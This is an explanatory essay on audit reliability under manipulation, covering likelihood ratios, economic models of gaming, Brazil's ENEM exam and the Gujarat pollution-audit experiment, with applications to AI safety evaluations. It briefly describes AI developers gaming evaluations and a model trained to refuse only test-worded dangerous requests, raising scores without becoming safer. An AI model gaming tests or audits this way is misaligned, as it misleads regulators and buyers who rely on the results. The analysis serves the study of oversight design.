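# Do safety audits stay informative when the audited party has reasons to shape the result?

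## What does an audit tell a decision maker, and when does it stop being useful?

A safety audit examines a product, or the practices of the firm behind it, against requirements set beforehand. Governments, investors and buyers have long relied on audits of factory emissions, vehicle exhausts and company accounts, and outside bodies have recently begun to examine advanced AI systems in a similar way. An audit provides evidence to someone who must make a decision and cannot examine the product without help.

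Every audit involves three parties. The audited party is the firm or developer whose product or practices are being examined. The auditor, also called an evaluator or assessor in AI, is the outside person or body that examines them. The decision maker acts on the report, and may be a regulator who permits a product, a buyer, an insurer, or a company board deciding on a release date. Decision makers usually have little other evidence. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that customers use an AI system's test scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot assess directly, and that regulators, who cannot observe those abilities either, rely on public scores, incident reports and press coverage.

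The audited party gains from a good result and often helps produce it. AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. How much a decision maker can still learn from an audit depends on the kind and extent of the audited party's influence.

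### Audit, certification and evaluation

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far that thing fulfils specified requirements. Certification comes afterwards, when a third party issues a statement that the thing has been shown to fulfil the requirements. The vocabulary adds that this statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. An audit can therefore end without a certificate, and someone who sees only the certificate misses most of what the auditor learned.

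Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation", the broadest of the terms, for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Scoring a system on a programming test is an evaluation even if nobody has decided what score is good enough. They reserve "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. An audit in their sense does both. They grade audits by assurance level, a stated measure of how much the auditor verified itself and how much it took on trust.

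Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a third-party auditor must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the product. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority, so a consultant who works on a firm's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if employed elsewhere. The definition of independence does not mention money. Conflicts of interest fall under a separate term, impartiality, so an auditor can count as a third party while depending on the audited party's fees for income.

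### What a pass is worth

An audit result is informative if it is more likely for safe systems than for unsafe ones, or the reverse. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which comes from medicine. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines a test result's likelihood ratio as how many times more likely patients with the disease are to get that result than patients without it. For a safety audit, the ratio is how many times more likely unsafe systems are to get a result than safe ones. A failed audit ought to have a ratio well above 1, because unsafe systems should fail more often than safe ones, and a pass ought to have a ratio well below 1. A result with a ratio of exactly 1 is equally likely for safe and unsafe systems, so it should not change the decision maker's beliefs.

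The decision maker multiplies the pre-audit odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio for the audit's result, then converts the new odds to a probability.

Suppose one system in ten is unsafe, and the audit fails 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. The decision maker releases a system only if the risk that it is unsafe is below 5%. Without an audit, the risk is 10%, so they release nothing.

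If 1,000 systems go through an honest audit, 80 of the 100 unsafe ones fail and 20 pass, while 90 of the 900 safe ones fail and 810 pass. So 20 of the 830 systems that pass are unsafe, or 2.4%. The ratio gives the same answer. An unsafe system passes with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9, so a pass has a ratio of 0.22. Multiplying that by the starting odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of about 1 to 40. The decision maker can release every system that passes. A failure has a ratio of 8 and raises the risk from 10% to 47%.

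If the makers of unsafe systems turn a share *g* of their failures into passes without making the systems safer, an unsafe system passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8*g*. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

| Share of unsafe systems' failures turned into passes | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest audit) | 20 | 810 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
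| 28% | 42 | 810 | 0.47 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 60 | 810 | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 87.5% | 90 | 810 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 810 | 1.11 | 11.0% |

When gaming converts 50% of failures into passes, the risk after a pass is 6.9%, and the pass no longer supports release. The pass is still informative because it lowers the estimated risk from 10%, but the decision maker would hold the system back whether it passed, failed or was never audited. Evidence is usable when it is informative enough to change which decision is best, allowing for possible gaming. In this example, the audit stops being usable once gaming converts a little over 28% of failures. It remains informative until that share reaches 87.5%, when unsafe and safe systems pass equally often and a pass leaves the estimated risk at 10%. Above 87.5%, a pass raises the estimated risk very slightly.

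The 28% threshold depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much risk the decision maker will accept, as well as on the audit itself. If 7% of systems were unsafe rather than 10%, the same half-gamed audit would leave a risk of 4.8% after a pass, and the decision maker could still release systems that pass.

It also matters whether the decision maker knows that the audit is half-gamed. A decision maker who thinks it is honest will estimate the risk after a pass at 2.4% and release all 870 systems that pass. Of these, 60 are unsafe, compared with 20 under an honest audit. By the decision maker's own standard, this is worse than having no audit and releasing nothing.

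The table assumes that makers of safe systems never game the audit. They have some reason to, because an honest audit wrongly fails 90 of their systems. If they also turned half of their failures into passes, 855 safe systems would pass alongside the 60 unsafe ones, and the risk after a pass would be 6.6%, still too high for release. A failure would remain as informative as in an honest audit, because 40 unsafe and 45 safe systems would fail, which again puts the risk at 47%.

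### Gaming and honest error

Gaming is any action that improves the audit result without a matching improvement in safety, whether or not it breaks a rule. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example from online safety. Software scores the harmfulness of the content a platform recommends, and the platform must keep the average score below a limit, such as 0.20. In the paper's constructed catalogue, every kind of harmful content has a version that scores at least 0.85, but one kind also has a reworked version, perhaps with a different caption or wording, that scores only 0.10. A platform that recommended only the reworked version would meet the limit even though everything it recommended was harmful.

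The definition depends on effect, whatever the motive, so a firm can game an audit without intending to, just by doing what its scores reward. In a simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built, developers learn from experience which investments raise their test scores fastest. Reasoning and coding count for more in the tests than they do for customers, and scores drift away from customer satisfaction even though nobody programmed the developers to deceive.

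This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an article about audits of British universities. It is a tendency more than a law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly, and that raising the measure can harm the goal when extreme gaps are common enough.

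Honest errors differ from gaming because nobody arranges them. In the worked example, they let 20 unsafe systems pass and made 90 safe ones fail before any gaming began. A decision maker who knows the error rates can allow for such mistakes by using the likelihood ratio.

Often nobody knows the error rates. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit work on five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and two small AI models. This type of audit edits the questions and measures how the score changes. The score should stay the same when only the wording changes but, on most benchmarks, should move when the edit changes the thing being tested. The researchers had no interest in a flattering result, yet they found a series of faults, none of them visible in the final numbers.

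On two benchmarks, one of their edits never reached the scoring program, so the models looked perfectly stable under a change they had not received. On one of those two, an earlier version of their software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. In the most striking case, a model scored 0.99 on a test of social stereotypes because the software had listed the stereotyped sentence of each pair as the correct answer and the model chose it nearly every time. The score looks like excellent fairness, and a decision maker who took it for a pass would have treated a result with a likelihood ratio above 1 as if it were below 1.

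Li and colleagues introduced one of the faults while repairing another. The repaired program looked for two particular answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common label, so rewording a question appeared to have no effect. Li and colleagues accepted none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed evidence, because two of the six checks they require were not yet fully in place. That result does not show that the benchmarks are bad, and a single case study cannot show how common such faults are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a reliability audit of cybersecurity tests, provides a little more evidence on frequency. It covered 120 combinations of a benchmark and a possible failure and found the failure in 34.

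An audit can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Honest errors can push a result either way, and there is no reason to expect larger errors when more money depends on the outcome. Gaming pushes results towards a pass, and firms that expect to fail have the most reason to try it.

An audited party can also exploit estimation error to game the result. Burnat and Davidson's *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026) includes a simulated firm that makes five estimates of the same quantity in each reporting round and reports the highest. Each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.04 around the true value, but the highest of the five is on average about 0.047 too high. An auditor who checked the method behind the reported figure would find nothing wrong with it.

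### Where the audited party can act

An audited party can influence the result at five points, from before the audit starts until well after it ends.

- It can choose the auditor, and so engage in auditor shopping, the practice of picking an auditor for expected leniency, which a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried to remove from pollution audits.
- It can choose what others see, by steering the auditor towards favourable material or by publishing good results and withholding bad ones.
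- It can fit the product to the test, so that the product does well on what the auditor measures and no better on what the auditor does not.
- It can limit access, and most outside evaluators of advanced AI had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, meaning that they could send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- It can change the product afterwards, as AI companies frequently do without giving outsiders the access they would need to assess the risks again.

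Firms do some of these things for legitimate reasons. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that firms withhold information from auditors because of commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver products, unawareness of the risks, and fear that sharing too much could endanger a system's security. The reason doesn't affect the decision maker's calculation. If restricted access means that the auditor catches 40% of unsafe systems instead of 80%, the risk after a pass is 6.9%, the same as when gaming hid half of the failures.

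A later change to the product can make even an accurate audit out of date. The 2.4% risk estimate may have been right when the auditor signed the report, but it applies to a version that customers may no longer be using.

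## Does pressure to look safe always make the evidence worse?

The more a firm stands to gain from a good audit result, the more it will spend on getting one. In the example of the 1,000 systems, this made a pass less informative because the makers of unsafe systems gamed the audit. If only the makers of safe systems had gamed it, the gap between the two groups' results would have widened, and a pass would have been slightly more informative than without gaming. Economists have worked out when pressure makes a score less informative, and in Brazil's school exams, pressure made scores more informative.

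### Quality and gaming skill in a single score

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who know that an observer is judging them by what they do. These people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on it. For a student, the natural action might be the mark they would get without cramming. The observer wants to know the natural action but sees only the mark, so a high mark may come from an excellent student or from an average one who games well. In an audit, the natural action is the score a product would earn if its maker did nothing to influence the result. It can be called "quality" for short, and gaming ability can be called "gaming skill".

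A follow-up by Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, uses a version simple enough to write down. A person with quality *η* and gaming skill *γ* chooses a score *x*. Raising the score above *η* costs (*x* − *η*)²/(2*mγ*), so the first extra point is cheap and each further point costs more. The number *m* measures how easily anyone can manipulate the score. The decision maker gives each person an allocation, such as a loan or a search ranking, that rises by *β* for every extra point. People keep adding points until the next one costs as much as it brings in. The cost of the next point is (*x* − *η*)/(*mγ*) and the gain is *β*, so they stop at

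*x* = *η* + *mβγ*.

The score is quality, *η*, plus a gaming term. If the decision maker reacts more strongly to the score, or the score becomes easier to manipulate, the gaming term grows while *η* stays the same. Differences between scores then depend more on gaming skill and less on quality. This is the main result of *Muddled Information*, which covers more cases than this formula.

The result depends on firms differing in gaming skill. If they are all equally skilled, each adds the same amount to its score, say five points, and an observer who knows the amount can subtract it without losing information, as Ball (2019) shows in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. Subtraction fails when the scale has a ceiling, because firms of different quality then bunch at the top, a possibility that Frankel and Kartik also examine. This matters for pass-or-fail audits, because once every firm games enough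 to pass, nobody can tell which would have failed without gaming.

The result also requires that high quality alone does not make high scores easy to get. In the classic signalling models that follow the economist Michael Spence, better people always find it easier to send a stronger signal, so the observer can learn their quality exactly, however much effort they put in. When people also differ in gaming skill, a mediocre person who is very good at gaming can send a stronger signal than a better person, so a stronger signal no longer reliably indicates higher quality.

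Frankel and Kartik point out that showing people's actions to an additional observer can worsen the information of those who were already watching, because more now depends on the result. An audit that serves one buyer well could therefore become less useful to that buyer once insurers and regulators also rely on it.

### When gaming adds information

A small example shows why pressure can also help. Suppose that the score is the sum of quality, gaming skill and measurement noise (the honest errors that every audit makes), each with a variance of 1. The share of the variation in quality that the score explains is the squared correlation between score and quality.

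Without gaming, the score has a variance of 2, of which quality contributes 1, so the score explains 50% of the variation in quality. If firms game the score and their skill at gaming is unrelated to their quality, the variance of the score rises to 3 and the share explained falls to 33%. If skill and quality have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance between score and quality is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the variance of the score is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, so the score explains 1.8²/4.6, or 70%, of the variation in quality.

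In this last case, better firms add more points by gaming, which spreads the scores of firms of different quality further apart while the noise stays the same size. Gaming makes the score more informative if the correlation is above about 0.37, and less informative if it is below.

Higher stakes multiply the gaming term, as a larger *β* does in the formula. The table shows how much of the variation in quality the score explains when the gaming term is one, two or three times its size in the example.

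| Correlation between gaming skill and quality | No gaming | Gaming × 1 | Gaming × 2 | Gaming × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 70% | 73% | 73% |

If the correlation between a firm's quality and its skill at gaming the audit is 0.5, mild pressure makes the score more informative, but strong pressure makes it less so. If the correlation is −0.5, meaning that worse firms tend to be better at gaming, doubling the gaming term makes the score worthless as evidence of quality. Tripling it makes a high score weak evidence of low quality.

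Gaming can add information in the example because the score is noisy even when nobody games. Frankel and Kartik's model, in which higher stakes reveal less about quality, has no such noise. Its score measures quality perfectly without gaming, so gaming can only take information away. If the example had no noise either, the share would fall from 100% to 50% when skill at gaming is unrelated to quality, and to 90% when the correlation is 0.8. A crude audit can therefore become more informative when better firms are also better at gaming, but a very precise one cannot.

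Theory does not settle which row of the table describes safety audits. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school tests, because well-off families provide both good schooling and test preparation. They find a negative one plausible among online sellers, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. A developer with a strong safety team could resemble the well-prepared student, because people who understand how a system fails also understand the tests. A developer that has skimped on safety has more to gain from gaming and perhaps fewer scruples. In the model, willingness to game raises the score in the same way as skill at gaming.

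### The exam that improved under pressure

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied an exam whose stakes rose while its structure stayed the same. Brazil created the ENEM, a national exam for school leavers, in 1998 to inform the public about how well high schools performed. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned it so that universities could use it for admissions. The federal universities, which are free and highly selective, had set their own entrance exams until then, and they switched to the ENEM at different times over the following years. Most Brazilians attend college in their home state, so the exam had high stakes in 2009 for students in São Paulo, where the federal universities switched that year, but much lower stakes for students in Rio de Janeiro until 2013.

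The researchers used data on about 2.5 million final-year students to compare how results changed across states and years. They chose schools where many students took the exam regardless of its role in admissions, so that the mix of test takers stayed stable. They linked the scores to national records of college attendance and employment.

Preparation for the exam did favour students who could afford it. A full switch to the ENEM by a state's federal universities raised private-school students' scores and left public-school students' scores about the same. The gap widened by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9% of its earlier size. The gap between public schools and private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation widened by 0.18 standard deviations.

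Yet the scores became better predictors. The correlation between a student's score and staying in college for three years rose by 23%, and the correlation with finishing a degree course within five years rose by 62%, both from fairly low levels. The correlation with enrolling in college at all rose by 0.036. The pattern also held among students on the same degree courses, so it was not due only to higher scores getting students into better courses. The evidence on wages was inconclusive because many students were still in college when the data ended.

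Reyes and colleagues found two main reasons for the improvement. One was that the students had learned useful things. Private-school students' lead grew in all seven areas of mathematics on the exam, and it tended to grow most in the skills that best predicted staying in college. The other was family background, because the resources that pay for test preparation also help students finish a degree. Controlling for type of school, family income, parents' education and race removed 37% of the gain in predicting three-year persistence and 60% of the gain in predicting five-year completion. Controlling for the particular high school as well removed more than 80% of each gain.

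There are good reasons to doubt that pressure would affect safety audits in the same way. Much of what the students did was learn mathematics, which improved both their scores and what universities wanted, so it was not gaming in the sense used here. A platform that rewords harmful content until a scoring program rates it as harmless improves its score without benefiting its users. Pressure would work on firms as it did on these students only if an audit were so broad, and so close to real use, that becoming safer was the easiest way to pass.

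The part of the gain that came from family background is also less useful to a regulator than to a university. A score that partly measures family resources can help a university choose students who will graduate. But a regulator checking whether a product is safe gains little from an audit that partly measures the firm's wealth, which the regulator could find in the firm's accounts.

The researchers could also check the scores against what later happened to a very large number of students. But serious accidents are rare, so a regulator who raised the stakes of an audit might wait many years to find out whether the results had become more or less informative. A correlation also describes the whole group, so it can rise even if a few of the worst firms, which auditors most need to find, become much better at hiding problems.

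Other research on school tests is less encouraging. Reyes and colleagues cite studies of tests that governments used to hold schools and teachers to account. Educators responded by teaching narrow skills, changing which pupils sat the test and sometimes cheating, and higher marks on those tests did not always carry over to tests with lower stakes. Unlike the Brazilian students, who had little control over their test, these educators had some, as audited firms often do.

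### Reacting less than the evidence warrants

Where pressure does harm the evidence, the decision maker can reduce that pressure, because it comes from how strongly they react to the score. Frankel and Kartik show that a decision maker who can commit to a rule in advance should react less to the score than the evidence alone would justify.

In their numerical example, quality and gaming skill are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, *m* is 1, and there is no noise. Before anyone games the score, it equals quality, so a naive decision maker raises the allocation by one unit per point. People then start gaming, and the average squared error of the decisions reaches 1.00, as large as if the decision maker had ignored the scores. A wiser decision maker keeps collecting new data and adjusting the rule as people adapt, until the rule settles at 0.68 units per point, with an error of 0.32.

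A decision maker who commits to a reaction of 0.59 does better, with an error of 0.29. The rule at 0.68 already makes the best use of the scores it produces, so reacting slightly less adds almost no error by itself, while the fall in gaming reduces error immediately. However, because people game less under the milder rule, their scores are more reliable, and the decision maker would then prefer to react at 0.74. That would cut the error to 0.26, but only while people still expected 0.59. Once they caught on, they would game more and the rule would drift back to 0.68.

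The recommended discount is moderate. When firms' skill at gaming the score is unrelated to their quality, the best reaction to commit to is at least 79% as strong as the one the decision maker would otherwise settle on, however easy the score is to manipulate. Commitment can help far more when the worst firms are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik identify extreme cases of this kind in which a decision maker who doesn't commit does barely better than one who ignores the data, while one who commits is almost perfectly accurate.

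Their advice reverses if the decision maker values gaming skill enough for its own sake. If the decision maker in the example cares about a weighted average of the two traits, they should react more strongly than the ordinary rule prescribes once gaming skill has more than 38% of the weight. A university that prizes the diligence behind exam preparation might be in that position, but it is hard to see why a safety regulator would be.

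Only a decision maker with market power can follow the advice. A single bank that underused credit data would lose out to competitors, and a single buyer of audited products would be in much the same position. A regulator whose rule binds the whole market has a better chance of following it.

Most audits measure several things, and the auditor can commit in advance to how it will combine them. Ball models an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that observes many features of a borrower, combines them by a fixed rule, and shows the lender only the resulting score. The best rule gives some features less weight than the lender would if it saw the raw data, and gives others more so that the score stays correct on average. A feature loses more weight if borrowers differ widely in their ability to distort it. It also loses more if it is especially informative about the borrower's quality,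 because the lender would otherwise rely on it heavily, giving borrowers the most reason to distort it.

In Ball's model, the lender makes better decisions with the score alone than with all the data, because a lender who saw the data would use it fully. Gaming does even less damage if the lender can commit in advance to how it will decide. This is a reason for safety auditors to publish a single grade and keep the underlying measurements private. But outsiders cannot check a grade without seeing what went into it, which is a strong argument for openness.

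### Raising the pass mark

Many audits can only pass or fail a product, so the decision maker cannot choose a milder reaction but can demand a higher score than the true requirement. Suppose a product needs a true score of 70 to be safe enough, a pass is worth €100,000 to the firm that makes it, and each faked point costs €10,000. A firm will then fake at most ten points. If the pass mark is 70, every firm with a true score of 60 or more can pass. If the pass mark is 80, firms below 70 would have to spend more on faking than a pass is worth, while firms at 70 or above can still pass.

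Firms with true scores between 70 and 80 now have to fake to pass, although their products are good enough. The decision maker designed the test expecting this. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) call faking "productive falsification" when an optimal test uses it in this way to improve decisions. The term comes from their 2022 paper on test design.

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) extends the analysis to products that must meet two requirements. The decision maker's first priority is never to approve an unqualified candidate, and the second is to approve as many qualified ones as possible, which reasonably describes many safety regulators. When candidates can only fake, the best tests are again stricter than the true requirements. With two requirements, however, the stricter tests also reject some qualified candidates. To limit that loss, the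 decision maker should make the rest of the procedure easy and give the tests one at a time in a known order.

The conclusion changes if candidates respond by really improving. Pass marks equal to the true requirements are then enough, and the decision maker should hold both tests at the same time. Qiu and Shan give the example of a bank that must meet targets for liquid assets and for leverage. If the tests come one after the other, the bank can build up liquid assets for the first and sell them before the second, whereas simultaneous tests require it to meet both targets at once.

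An audit designer needs to know whether firms will improve their safety or only their audit results, and the same activity can do either. Training an AI system to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer if it learns to refuse them however users phrase them. If it learns to refuse only requests worded like those in the test, the training has raised its score without making it safer.

The right pass mark also depends on how much faking costs. In the example, a firm that can fake a point for €5,000 could add 20 points and pass with a true score of 60, while a firm that refuses to fake would fail with a true score of 79. When firms differ in their ability or willingness to fake, a higher pass mark can reject an honest firm's safe product and let through a skilled faker's unsafe one.

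### Testing again and again

Many regulators can test repeatedly before they decide. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model a decision maker who can approve a candidate, reject it, or keep it on probation at a cost. Their main example is an employer with a new worker, but they also mention regulators who choose the frequency and design of audits. During probation, the decision maker can look for conclusive proof that the candidate is good, proof that it is bad, or both. A bad candidate can pay a running cost to imitate a good one, and the tests cannot distinguish the two while it does.

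Testing harder can then yield less information. If the tests are searching enough, a bad candidate finds imitation worth the effort, and the results become useless. To keep learning, the decision maker must keep the sum of two quantities no greater than the ongoing burden of imitation: the rate of passes on offer times what a bad candidate would gain from passing, and the rate of failures it faces times what it would lose by failing.

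This budget can be tight under one of the policies they study, in which the decision maker looks only for proof of quality and approves nobody without it. The highest usable rate of passes is then the monthly cost of imitation divided by the value of approval. If approval is worth €10 million and imitation costs €1 million a month, a good candidate waits ten months on average. If imitation costs only €250,000 a month, the average wait is 40 months.

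Decision makers who cannot commit to future tests will usually devote all their testing to one kind of evidence, looking only for failures or only for passes, and will test less intensively the longer they go without a result. Cetemen and Dilmé find that they either reach the right decision after a burdensome delay or decide at once and risk a mistake. They decide at once when imitation takes little effort and probation is burdensome. When there is a delay, good candidates wait longer if the test looks for failures, and bad candidates wait longer if it looks for passes.

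When the decision maker can commit to a testing policy, any testing that takes place continues at a constant intensity, even when they are almost certain of the answer. Under one such policy, they search for failures as hard as they can and withhold approval until proof of quality arrives, even after a long absence of failures has made them nearly sure that the candidate is good. Cetemen and Dilmé acknowledge that such a commitment may be hard to sustain. A regulator who is 99% sure that a product is safe would find it hard to keep it off the market while the delay costs its maker money every month.

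### Assumptions that safety audits strain

These remedies require the designer of a test to know how hard it is to game. Perez-Richet and Skreta allow the difficulty to vary with hidden traits such as gaming ability or discomfort with lying, but their designer still knows how common each trait is and how it affects the difficulty. Researchers can sometimes estimate such things. Ball describes a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule that accounted for estimated manipulation outperformed one that ignored it. But a regulator of advanced AI has only a few developers to learn from, and their products and methods change quickly, so an estimate could be out of date before the regulator used it.

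Some gaming also costs a firm almost nothing. The simulated firm that reported the highest of five honest estimates paid only for the four extra estimates. When a firm can fake a large improvement at almost no cost, no achievable pass mark will keep unsafe products out, and the budget for repeated testing shrinks towards zero. In that case, making gaming more expensive has to come before fine-tuning weights or pass marks.

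Cetemen and Dilmé rely on tests that can give conclusive proof. They also consider tests with errors, but only errors the decision maker could choose to avoid. Safety audits have errors that nobody can avoid, and no set of tests can prove that a complex product will never fail.

In these models, the audited party has few ways to influence the result. It can distort what the test measures, but it cannot pick the tester, restrict access, change the product after approval or suppress a bad result. A separate body of theory on selective disclosure covers the suppression of bad results.

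A decision maker who adopts a deliberately cautious rule will be tempted to relax it later, which makes commitment both valuable and difficult. Once a product passes under the rule, the decision maker has good evidence that the rule was too cautious in that case, and the product's maker has a strong incentive to say so. A law that fixes the rule in advance can help the decision maker resist this temptation, but it also makes the rule slow to change when firms find new ways to game it.

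Ball's intermediary can keep to its rule and, like the lender, wants accurate decisions. An auditor whose next contract depends on the audited party has a reason to choose weights and pass marks that favour its client.

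## What happens when the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor?

In most audit markets, the audited firm hires and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market that worked differently. An auditor may lose a client by failing it, but loses nothing by passing an unsafe product unless somebody discovers the mistake. The decision maker, who bears the consequences of a wrong pass, usually has no part in hiring the auditor.

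### How leniency attracts clients

Auditor shopping can make a pass much weaker evidence of safety, even if every auditor is honest and keeps its standards fixed. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. Half the auditors are strict and catch 80% of unsafe systems, while the other half are lenient and catch 20%. Both wrongly fail 10% of safe systems. If firms choose auditors at random, 50 unsafe systems and 810 safe ones pass, so 5.8% of passing systems are unsafe. If the makers of unsafe systems all go to lenient auditors, 80 unsafe systems pass and that share rises to 9.0%, close to the 10% risk the decision maker faced before the audit.

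A decision maker who knew which auditors were lenient could correct for shopping. In the example, a pass from a strict auditor would then carry no risk, because makers of unsafe systems never use strict auditors, and a pass from a lenient auditor would carry a 16% risk. Shopping works when clients know more than the decision maker about how strict auditors are. This is likely, because clients talk to auditors before hiring them. Auditors who want more business then have a reason to become lenient and to let potential clients know it.

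Price competition makes this worse. A client that only wants a passing report gains nothing from careful measurement, so an auditor who skips it can charge less and win the contract. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. But three visits to a typical textile factory, with sampling and laboratory analysis, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. A regulator can compare prices with costs without measuring any pollution, and a price far below cost is good evidence that the auditor is not doing the work.

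### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Highly polluting factories had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a yearly report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit no more than 15 factories a year. No audit firm could audit a factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify auditors who submitted false reports. Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator did little with them beyond filing them.

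The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. A lottery put 233 of them under reformed rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the ordinary ones. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
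- Engineering colleges carried out backchecks, which are unannounced repeat measurements, on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories under the ordinary rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For airborne dust from chimneys, the auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured those factories would have had no reason to make them look worse.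 Many auditors had therefore probably written down a figure that would pass without attracting attention, without measuring anything.

The table covers all the pollutants in that final round of measurements. Its last two rows are calculated from the published results, on the assumption that auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit.

| | Ordinary rules | Reformed rules |
|---|---|---|
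| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a reading over the limit passed | 65% | 14% |
| Share of passes that were really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 81%. Under the ordinary rules, a pass was only slightly informative. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.65, so it lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit from 44% to 34%. That drop is too small to guide enforcement, which is consistent with the regulator's habit of ignoring the reports. Under the reformed rules, the ratio was about 0.14. Some false reporting continued, and auditors put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

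Work under the reformed rules paid more, so it might have attracted better auditors. The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year (9 of 42 firms in 2009 and 15 of 34 in 2010). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed rules. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so a change in who did the auditing cannot explain the result. Higher income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest, since it would have affected a firm's work under both sets of rules. When the researchers also compared each firm's readings with the backchecks, the estimate was in the same direction but less certain, because far fewer factories had both measurements.

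The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the factories and found that emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed rules than under the original ones. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than mild offenders, who had little reason to change.

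A few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary rules account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations and other samples from them were also very high. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300.

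### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group received the whole package and there were too few factories to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. With a higher fee alone, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With backchecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because factories would still hire them. Random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

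The evidence about two parts of the reform is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the reformed rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group, after a year of decline. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks may have had one too. In the final round, auditors reported more accurately at factories under the ordinary rules if the colleges had recently backchecked another of their clients, presumably because they realised that any of their other audits could be checked as well.

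Backchecking 20% of readings was enough to make sustained lying risky. If each reading were selected independently, an auditor who falsified ten would have had an 89% chance of having at least one backchecked. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of falsification, but a consistent gap across many readings is hard to attribute to that variation.

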